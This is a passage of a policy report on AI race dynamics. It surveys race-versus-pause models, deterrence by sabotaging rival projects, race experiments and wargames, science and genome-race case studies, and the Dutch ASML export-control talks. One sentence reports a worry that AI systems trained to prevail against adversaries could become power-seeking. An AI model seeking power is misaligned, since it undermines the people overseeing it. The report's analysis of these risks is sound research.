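With those payoffs, the problem is whether the racers can trust each other. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation published *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* in 2026. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that this paper combines both views in one model, which includes returns on investment before the race ends and states' beliefs about costs and when AGI will arrive.

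Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a disaster would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to suit both sides. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control of the technology, on the same scale. C can exceed 1, since extinction would be worse than losing to a rival. The other inputs are the winner's advantage, the capability gap, and the uncertainty about whether the technology can be built.

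Their formulas give the value of C above which each state would pause. In the table below, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. The frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice.

| State | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Frontrunner | pauses at any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

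When two states are evenly matched, a race is the only stable outcome if C is below 1.6, and a pause is the only one if C is above 8.9. Between those values, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. When the states are unequal and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The frontrunner still wins 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to just under 6%. In this model, then, a leader can remove more than half of the danger by itself and will do so out of self-interest.

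That result depends on how the model defines pausing. A state that pauses can still win, because it continues development at maximum safety but reduced speed. If both states pause, one of them still obtains superintelligence safely. The formulas therefore describe careful development better than a moratorium on building the technology. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence does not show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against supremacy over its rival.

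### How long a mutual pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) includes two features of AI competition that the other models leave out: followers copy the leader's work, and computing power keeps growing during a pause. The follower in Gan's main scenario is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not estimate them from data.

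The model covers the period from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and spends the time on safety research, it falls to 29%. If both pause for twelve months, it falls to 27%, so the follower's cooperation adds very little to a pause of that length. Cooperation matters for longer pauses, because after twelve months the follower would overtake a leader that had stopped alone. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%.

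However, these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final stage, for instance because it uses its AI to stop the follower's dangerous project. If the follower also continues to the final stage, the leader's twelve-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. The case for the leader pausing on its own therefore depends heavily on whether it can stop the follower's project after finishing first.

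A badly designed national rule can increase the danger. If the leader had no rival, a monthly ceiling on its own risk would lower the chance that its programme causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a follower racing it, the same ceiling raises the chance of a catastrophe from either country from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development and the follower catches up when both systems are most dangerous.

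Gan then asks how long two countries would keep to a mutual pause of 36 months if either could break it in secret. In his example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating does not pay if inspectors catch it in time with a probability of at least

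(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

The time available to catch a secret programme shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries' AI stands still, but their stock of chips grows, so a programme that starts later takes less time to reach the leader's level. The follower would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster to keep the odds of catching it at 32%, and the agreement ends at month 18.9, when inspection costs more than cooperation is worth to each country. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

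The dates depend on invented payoffs, as Gan stresses, but the reason the agreement weakens does not. Close rivals have the most trouble starting an agreement. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for the agreement to start at the assumed cost of monitoring.

The threat to restart the race must also be believable. In Gan's example, governments perceive mild risks. When he uses the scenario's own risks instead, a race is so deadly that the leader would rather let a cheat win than resume racing. No amount of monitoring can then deter cheating until six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a very high hazard also makes racing a poor threat, but the firms no longer need a threat because each prefers to hold back anyway. Gan's cheat, however, still has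 a reason to advance because it expects to gain control over its rival.

### A rival's veto by threat of sabotage

In these models, an actor can respond to a rival that races only by racing too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes another response, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would disable the project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by physical attack as a last resort. Since every major state could expect this, none would try to build superintelligence.

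If they are right, a follower could block the leader's bid for dominance even while well behind. With Gan's payoffs, even a one-in-three chance of stopping the project would be enough to deter the leader, provided that sabotage left the leader no better off than an open race would.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a veto would last. They expect deterrence to delay progress rather than stop it, because better algorithms and chips gradually reduce the need for large data centres, which are visible targets. A well-defended project might also withstand everything short of a missile strike, in which case its rivals could enforce the veto only by risking a war between nuclear powers. A government might even order a strike because it wrongly believed that a forbidden project was under way. Deterrence also requires every important decision-maker to know what is forbidden and to believe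 that others will enforce the ban. This is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons because the technology keeps changing.

They also worry that states would train their AI systems to prevail against a powerful adversary, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. But a race also risks nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which risk is greater. They still think deterrence might be worth its dangers if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed close and no better protection existed.

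### More racers, uncertain danger

All these models have two racers, and adding more usually makes restraint harder. An exception is when firms can observe each other perfectly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their ceiling on the frontier then still holds with more firms, since each one that stops knows that the next will see it and follow. But if a company is 90% sure it can trust each of four rivals, and their choices are independent, it can be only 66% sure it can trust them all. A leader that waits for its nearest follower gains little if a third racer is close behind and refuses to slow down.

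The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* always know exactly where the safety threshold is, so they can advance along it without risk. AI developers can measure what a system does on tests, but nobody knows at what capability it would become uncontrollable. So even firms that were fully open with each other could cross the threshold together by mistake.

Firms may also disagree about the danger. Suppose that, in the earlier example with cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.25, one firm estimates the hazard at 0.05 a year and the other at 0.3. The first expects to earn more by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does. The second will slow down while it leads, but this delays the frontier only until the first catches up, much as in the min(P, L) formula. Fudenberg and Koh do not solve this case, but their cutoffs suggest that the most confident racer would determine how fast the frontier advances.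 Evidence that changed that racer's mind could therefore slow the race more than a long pause by the worried one.

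## Experiments and natural experiments on the weight of one participant

In a race model, one participant's effect depends on how the others respond, which the modeller decides. Laboratory experiments put people in a similar position and record what they do. Natural experiments use real events that changed who was taking part, such as a sudden death or the arrival of a new firm.

### A race played in pairs

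In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to act for a company racing for technological supremacy. The game builds on the evolutionary model by Han and colleagues. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

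The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points.

Only the winner, or both players in a tie, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

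Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices that 338 of them made from the second round onwards. The last two columns below show what each player could expect to earn if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27.2 |
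| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 90%, two Unsafe players give up almost nine-tenths of what they could have earned, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. Players' taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, also did not predict how they would race. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe than those in the other two groups.

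The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In a simple regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. With an overall rate of 58%, that corresponds to choosing Unsafe roughly 67% of the time after an Unsafe move and 46% after a Safe one. The effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, where the odds rose by only a third and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

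The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was significant only when the regression controlled for the player's first move. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern appears to reverse, with players further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression, which doesn't let the effect of a player's position depend on the previous round's choices, gives no sign that players who were behind took more risks. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people take risks in response to other people's risk-taking better than the idea that they do so because they have fallen behind.

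The results are discouraging for a player who always stays Safe. The rival is probably a little more careful than it would otherwise be. But each Unsafe choice moves a player an extra half step, so whoever makes more of them wins, and a player who makes none can at best tie. If the rival chose Unsafe 46% of the time and each round were independent, it would stay Safe throughout a race of nine rounds, the average length, less than once in 200 races. The true figure is probably higher, since some people are consistently careful. When the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, a rival that plays Unsafe once in nine rounds takes the whole prize and runs only a 10% risk of a setback.

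Fernández Domingos and Han show that, for this reason, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can respond to each other's moves. Starting Safe and then copying the opponent does better. Against someone who always plays Unsafe, the copier falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, earning 16.6 points on average with no risk of a setback, compared with 5.4 for a player who always plays Safe. Playing Unsafe from the start would earn 27.2 at a maximum risk of 60% but only 6.8 at 90%, so at 90% a player does better by deliberately finishing second.

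That advice depends on a peculiar rule that the loser escapes the danger. In a race whose disaster would hit everyone, finishing second would give no protection. The experiment also can't show how a board of directors or a government would behave, because its players were strangers with a few pounds at stake who never met again. And because the opponents' moves weren't randomized, Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the link between one player's move and the next player's as causal. Pairing people with a programmed rival that always plays Safe would be a cleaner test of what one careful racer can achieve.

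The experiment had only two players per race, but one racer's influence should depend heavily on how many others there are. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in groups of two to five. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models, so the results don't settle how group size matters. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play also responded quite differently to their opponents and to their position. Pham and colleagues found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff, and that describing the same game differently could change its choices. Using such simulations as a substitute for human racers would therefore be unwise.

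### Giving first

Economists have much better evidence on whether people follow a good example, because in many experiments they choose the leader at random. The standard design is the public-goods game. Each member of a group receives some points and can keep them or put them into a common fund, and each point in the fund returns a fixed amount to every member. In a group of four with a return of 0.4, a member who contributes a point loses 0.6 points, but the group receives 1.6 in total. A purely selfish player gives nothing, even though everyone would be better off if everyone gave.

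In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Levati, Werner Güth and others (2007) let one group member contribute before the rest, who could see the amount. Groups with such a leader contributed more than groups whose members all decided at once, and the increase was largest when the leader could also exclude members. It made no significant difference whether one person led throughout or the members took turns. When the researchers left it to the groups to install a leader, only a minority managed it, although groups with leaders did much better.

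Later experiments have not all found an effect. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) therefore pooled the original data from 14 studies, with 369 groups in total, and found that a leader raises contributions and that the increase lasts. But groups in which the designated member gave last did no better than groups with no leader.

Across such experiments, followers give on average about 79% of what the leader gives. Suppose that four members start with 20 points each, and every point given returns 0.4 points to each member. If the leader gives all 20 and each follower gives 15.8, the leader ends up with about 27 points and each follower with about 31. Each would have 20 if nobody gave anything and 32 if everybody gave everything. The leader therefore does better than in a group that gives nothing if followers give more than half of what it gives, but it still earns less than they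 do. Eisenkopf and Kölpin confirm this "leader's curse" in the pooled data. They also find that leaders don't cut their contributions over time any more than followers do.

A leader's example can lower giving as well as raise it. Followers tend to give little when the leader does, so a selfish leader can make a group less generous than it would have been with no leader.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin's theoretical model suggests when one example is decisive. It assumes that some people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to give if enough others do, and that the rest free-ride when they follow. If the conditional cooperators expect very few free riders, they give whatever the leader does. If they expect a great many, they give nothing whatever the leader does. The leader's choice determines theirs only in the range between. By giving, the leader shows that at least one member is not a free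 rider, and this raises the share of free riders that the others will tolerate among themselves by a factor of

(N − 1) / (N − 2)

where N is the size of the group. The factor is 1.5 in a group of four and 1.125 in a group of ten, so in this model a single good example reassures people less as the group grows. The pooled data agree in part. Followers in larger groups responded less uniformly to their leader, but total contributions were higher. Most of the groups had three or four members, however, and experimenters usually lower the return in larger groups, which makes the comparison difficult.

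In these games, a follower who gives less than the leader gains a few points but cannot take the leader's place, whereas a racer that slows down gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. The experiments are therefore more relevant to a company that publishes its safety research, which everyone can use, than to a company that pauses. Experimenters also choose leaders by lot, but a company that sets an example chooses the moment and the terms, and its competitors may suspect that it is asking for a standard it can meet more easily than they can.

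### Wargames of an AI race

Wargames include features that these small games leave out, such as secrecy, theft and military force, but they allow less experimental control. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had eight to twelve players. They formed four teams, usually representing the governments of the United States and China and one large technology company from each country. In every turn, which represented about two years, each team chose up to two policies and divided its research effort, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice.

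No team in any session delayed deploying the most advanced AI in the game because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators almost always gave the deploying team that choice explicitly, and many players already worried about AI risk. Teams that spoke at length about safety in earlier turns still cut corners near the end.

A single team could break an agreement far more easily than create one. A few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but at least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. In quite a few other sessions, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Changes of party in the White House also disrupted agreements, since other states could no longer rely on American promises.

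More than one team often reached the most advanced AI in the final turn. Each then rolled separately to see whether its system was safe, and one failure was enough for a bad ending. If each team had a 20% chance of failure, the chance of a bad ending would be 49% with three teams and 36% if one of them held back. Under these rules, one team's restraint therefore lowers the risk even if nobody copies it, but most of the risk remains.

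Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and damaged trust between states. They tried adding other kinds of participant in early, less structured versions of the game. Those with neither advanced AI research of their own nor the authority to govern it could do very little and seldom affected the outcome.

Some of these results follow from the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote up the lessons in the paper, and they had completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The ending also affects the results, because a team that deploys in the last turn faces no consequences in later turns. The sessions are useful for finding moves that one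 participant might make, such as a runner-up's attack, but not for estimating how likely a real government or company would be to make them.

### When a leading scientist dies

Experimenters cannot remove a leading participant from a real field of research, but some die at times unrelated to how the research is going. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang identified 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly and early, while still active. They tracked these scientists' co-authors and compared them with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors were still alive.

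After a star scientist died, collaborators' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was concentrated among those who had worked on similar subjects, rather than those who had worked in the same place or been personally closest to the star. The researchers concluded that the collaborators had chiefly lost a source of ideas.

A field doesn't necessarily slow down when a dead scientist's collaborators publish less, because other people can move in. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died early. They defined each field narrowly, as the papers most closely related to one of the star's own, and compared it with similar fields whose star was still living. Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about a fifth. Papers by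 scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% on average, and within about five years this made up for the collaborators' decline.

The newcomers drew on different earlier research from the people they replaced, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star's position while the star was alive. Few of the stars had used formal power over journals or grants to keep rivals out. But newcomers stayed away more often if the star's remaining collaborators held such power or formed a tight group.

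If these fields are a guide, a leading participant has little lasting effect on the pace of research but a larger one on its direction. Others soon filled the gap, which fits the history of simultaneous discovery, but they did so with different work. What matters in a race is whether a particular discovery was delayed, and counts of papers cannot be used to tell.

A company's withdrawal from a race might turn out differently from a star scientist's death for several reasons. A life-science field has a large pool of trained people who can enter with an ordinary grant, while a newcomer to frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. A dead scientist's knowledge is partly lost, whereas a company's staff, equipment and customers can go to its competitors within months, which might make a company easier to replace than a star. Death is also permanent, but a company's pause may be temporary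 or tactical, so competitors have to guess when it will return and may hesitate to invest in taking its place.

### Celera and the human genome

The race to read the human genome shows what can happen when a new participant enters. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines, announced a new firm, soon named Celera, that would read the genome in three years for a fraction of the cost. The public project divided the genome into large, mapped pieces and read them one by one, while Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once, read the fragments and have computers put them in order.

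The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the public project, responded within days by increasing its funding. That autumn the American agencies moved the target date for a complete sequence forward to 2003 and added a new goal, a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the target for the draft forward to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in the same week of February 2001. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

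After Celera entered the race, the much larger public project sped up by about two years. That gain is better seen as an upper limit on Celera's effect than as an estimate of it. Sequencing was getting faster anyway, and Perkin-Elmer sold its newest machines to the public laboratories as well as supplying them to Celera. Two leaders of the public project, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had already proposed a faster programme in the mid-1990s. Celera may have removed the political obstacles to a plan that some in the public project already wanted.

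Celera also owed some of its speed to the public laboratories, which put new sequence online within a day. Celera added this sequence to its own data. Waterston, Eric Lander and Sulston argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that the firm's published genome depended heavily on theirs, which Celera's scientists disputed. The race officially ended in a tie, and that result does not show when either side would have finished without the other.

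Celera's effect on how people used the results is easier to measure, because its control over the data varied from gene to gene. The firm sold access to its database and restricted what users could do with it. Once the public project had also sequenced a gene, anyone could use it freely. Celera's rights therefore lasted two years at most, and all had ended by 2003. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared the nearly 1,700 genes that only Celera held in 2001 with genes that had been public from the start. She also compared the Celera genes before and after they became public.

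Williams estimated that Celera's intellectual property rights reduced later scientific research and product development, such as diagnostic tests, by 20% to 30%. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended. Researchers seem to have put their early effort into the genes that were free to use, and research on the other genes did not catch up. Celera's lead of no more than two years did not affect who eventually had the sequence, but it had a lasting effect on the direction of research.

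She compares what happened with a world in which those genes had been public all along, not one in which Celera never existed. Without Celera, some of them might have remained unsequenced for longer, so the estimate does not establish whether the firm's entry did more harm than good.

The genome race differed from most races between companies or states. Both sides knew that the goal was achievable and what would count as reaching it, and one of them wanted to give the results away. A firm entering a race against a secretive competitor would have less to copy. The genome race is also a single case, so Celera's effect can't be measured by comparison with a similar race that it didn't enter. The same problem affects any attempt to measure how ChatGPT or DeepSeek's R1 changed the pace of AI.

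## Supply-chain chokepoints: what the Dutch gained from ASML

A country outside a technological race may still influence it if the racers need something only that country can supply. The Netherlands is the best available test. It has no frontier AI developer, but the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography. Other middle powers, meaning states with real economic or technical weight other than the United States and China, would like a similar position. They can't match the two leaders' spending, and they fear losing access to the leaders' AI, as happened briefly in June 2026 when an American order led Anthropic to suspend its strongest models. They hope a chokepoint will give them leverage, the ability to change another actor's decision by threatening harm.

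### How dependence becomes power

Albert Hirschman set out the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His "influence effect", as the economist Barry Eichengreen explains it, arises when a dominant state arranges its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. Suppose that one country sends 40% of its exports to a neighbour, which sends only 2% of its own exports in return. Stopping trade would hurt the first country far more, so the neighbour can obtain concessions without actually doing it. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his own book for describing such imbalances without asking how they might correct themselves. A country that depends heavily on one partner has a strong reason to find another.

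Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Payments, data and components pass through a few central hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what goes through it or cut others off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. A hub doesn't always give power to the country in which it sits. One of Farrell and Newman's cases is SWIFT, a Belgian company that runs the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. The United States has used its influence over that system against terrorists and nuclear proliferation.

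In *States and Markets* (1988), the political economist Susan Strange defined structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done". A state has it over production if it can determine what others make, by what means and for what reward. Strange thought the information-rich parts of an industry confer most of this power, and American companies dominate chip design and supply much of the software used for it.

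### A machine that nobody else can build

Much of the evidence on the Dutch case comes from *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a 2026 study by Dylan, a Harvard scholar who signs with a first name only and previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. The study draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials and sets three tests for a chokepoint: it has few substitutes, newcomers face high barriers, and customers can't easily innovate around it. In *Technological Chokepoints*, a 2026 Tony Blair Institute paper, Sim, Smith and Kakkad also ask how much a country would lose without the technology and whether its government could realistically do anything about that.

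A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Washing and etching then turn the pattern into part of a circuit. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and can make chips down to the generation known as 7 nm. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and make chips of the 5 nm generation and later ones.

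An EUV machine produces its light by firing a laser at 50,000 tin droplets a second, hitting each one twice and heating the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine steers it through a vacuum with mirrors made of hundreds of layers, each nanometres thick. Only the German company Zeiss can make these mirrors.

ASML passes all three of Dylan's tests. Nikon still competes with it in DUV immersion machines, but nobody does in EUV. EUV cost an estimated tens of billions of dollars to develop. A rival with that much money would still lack the experience of ASML's engineers, who work beside the machines in customers' factories and can learn some repairs only by doing them. Canon has invested for years in a method that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but has not found a way to keep such fine stamps from wearing out. Sim and colleagues think a second source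 of EUV machines would take years to create, even with heavy investment.

ASML is a Dutch company, but its EUV machines rely on American and German technology. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, with lasers from the German company Trumpf. Another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose, and ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

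ASML owes its EUV licence partly to American politics. After Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. Trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, so the consortium welcomed ASML, which later bought the leading American lithography company and its EUV licence. Another company could probably have taken ASML's place in the late 1990s, but none could by the time chips became central to the AI race.

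Because ASML's machines use American technology, the US government has a legal claim over them. Its foreign direct product rule lets it control goods made abroad with American technology or software. The Dutch government has no equivalent power over American goods.

### The talks of 2022 to 2024

The Dutch government withdrew the licence for EUV machines bound for China in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). Chinese chipmakers could still buy DUV immersion machines, and the later talks were about those.

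In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment and then urged its allies to adopt similar rules. President Biden raised the subject of DUV immersion machines with Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte in January 2023. Later that month, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded an unpublished deal under which the Dutch would limit exports to China.

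The controls that followed divided the machines by overlay, the error in lining up a new pattern with the one beneath it.

| Date | Government | What came under control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i (overlay of 1.50 nm or less) |
| October 2023 | United States | Less precise models, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i (above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm), if meant for making advanced chips |
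| September 2024 | Netherlands | Machines in the same 1.50 to 2.4 nm range |
| December 2024 | United States | Re-exports of ASML machines from third countries, under the foreign direct product rule |

American export law normally does not cover foreign goods with only a small share of American content. The October 2023 rule set that share at zero for these ASML machines, so a single American part put a machine built in the Netherlands under American control. Eleven months later, the Dutch adopted the limits Washington had already set, so the American rule stopped applying and licensing decisions returned to the Dutch government.

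ASML used the delay before the export controls took full effect to sell more machines to China. In September 2023, the Dutch government issued licences that allowed shipments of the newly controlled machines until January 2024. Reports suggest that 21 DUV machines went to China in October and another 16 in November. From 2022 to 2023, China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14% to 29%, and its share of DUV immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%.

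American officials objected when they saw the scale of the shipments. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him too. According to one American official, Wennink had blamed the Dutch government. In January 2024, about a year after the deal, the Dutch revoked the licences for the NXT:2050i and 2100i. ASML kept selling other models to China, and Chinese customers still accounted for 70% of its DUV immersion sales that year.

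### Did the Dutch have leverage?

The talks are a useful test because the two governments wanted different things. Dylan's interviewees agreed that the Netherlands would not have imposed these controls when it did without American pressure. Dutch policy on China had hardened, but it focused on reducing dependence on Chinese imports. Lost sales would also hurt ASML's suppliers, which the company paid €16 billion in 2024.

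Some evidence suggests that the Dutch could bargain. The American export controls of October 2022 put American equipment makers, especially Lam Research, at a disadvantage, and officials presented the controls as a sacrifice that would persuade allies to follow. Alan Estevez, the responsible under secretary, called them a "down payment". The controls also addressed a Dutch complaint that American tools were helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV machines. ASML could then go on selling to China for months. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice.

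Dylan nevertheless concludes that ASML by itself gave the Dutch little leverage. The United States would not have adopted the 2022 controls without expecting them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The Dutch and the Americans had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch cancelled the disputed licences soon after the Americans noticed them. Washington could also have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use.

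The United States held back mainly because the Biden administration was committed to its alliances. Some of the former American officials also worried that allies would redesign their products without American parts, which would weaken American control in the long run. None of the officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason. Several thought in hindsight that they should have pushed harder or sooner.

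The study is a preview of a forthcoming paper and doesn't give the number of people interviewed, so "not a single former US official" could mean three people or thirty. Former officials may also prefer to remember restraint as their own choice. The agreed timetable is weak evidence against leverage, since the Dutch may have bargained for the delay. The study also doesn't describe the Dutch ever threatening to withhold machines. Their trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, came closest in November 2022, when she said that "the Americans need us too". The interviews are therefore better evidence that an unspoken threat had little effect than that an explicit one would have failed.

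The most important finding for the race is that the United States could have imposed much the same controls without Dutch consent, though this would have done some damage to the alliance. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues the opposite, that Washington doesn't control the most important lever in its contest with China. That is true of manufacturing, since no American company can build an EUV machine, but American law applies to ASML, the only company that can.

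Dylan draws three conditions for real leverage from the case:

- The middle power controls a chokepoint that the leading power can't easily replace.
- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- The middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute lasts.

The Netherlands meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, because ASML sells almost entirely to Asia and the United States. Less than 1% of its 2025 revenue came from Europe, according to Casteels, so the Dutch could hardly cut off ASML's customers without ruining ASML. The country also fails the third, since it relies on the United States for military protection and access to the financial system.

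A threat works if the target believes it and would lose less by giving way than by suffering the threatened harm. A government with more to lose than its opponent may still prevail if it cares enough about the outcome. But the Dutch had only the right to sell some older machines to China at stake, which was hardly worth a break with their main ally.

If American restraint depended on one administration's view of alliances, it could disappear with that administration. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they did not, the foreign direct product rule would extend to any machine with even one American component. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales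 at risk at up to $9 billion.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026). American lawmakers then hoped to attach the bill, known as the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill in December. If it passes, Sjoerdsma plans to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Boursorama's *Les Pays-Bas demanderont à Washington de ne pas appliquer la loi MATCH*, and to consider countermeasures with the European Union. The EU could forbid its companies to comply, but the trade analyst Sanne van der Lugt warned that Europe could ignore the act only if it were ready for a full-scale trade conflict. China has also threatened countermeasures, so the Dutch are under pressure from both sides.

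### Stronger together?

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that chokepoints work together to deter an attack. They compare the chip supply chain to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. TSMC's factories in Taiwan need Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals. An invader that captured the factories would soon have none of these, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

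This gives China a reason not to invade Taiwan, but it doesn't help the Netherlands resist the United States, which is in the same bloc. Pham and Scholten also warn that each new export control weakens the deterrent by encouraging China to build its own equipment, although the assessments they find credible put a working Chinese EUV machine no earlier than 2030. They would limit controls to technologies with direct military uses and state the conditions for lifting them.

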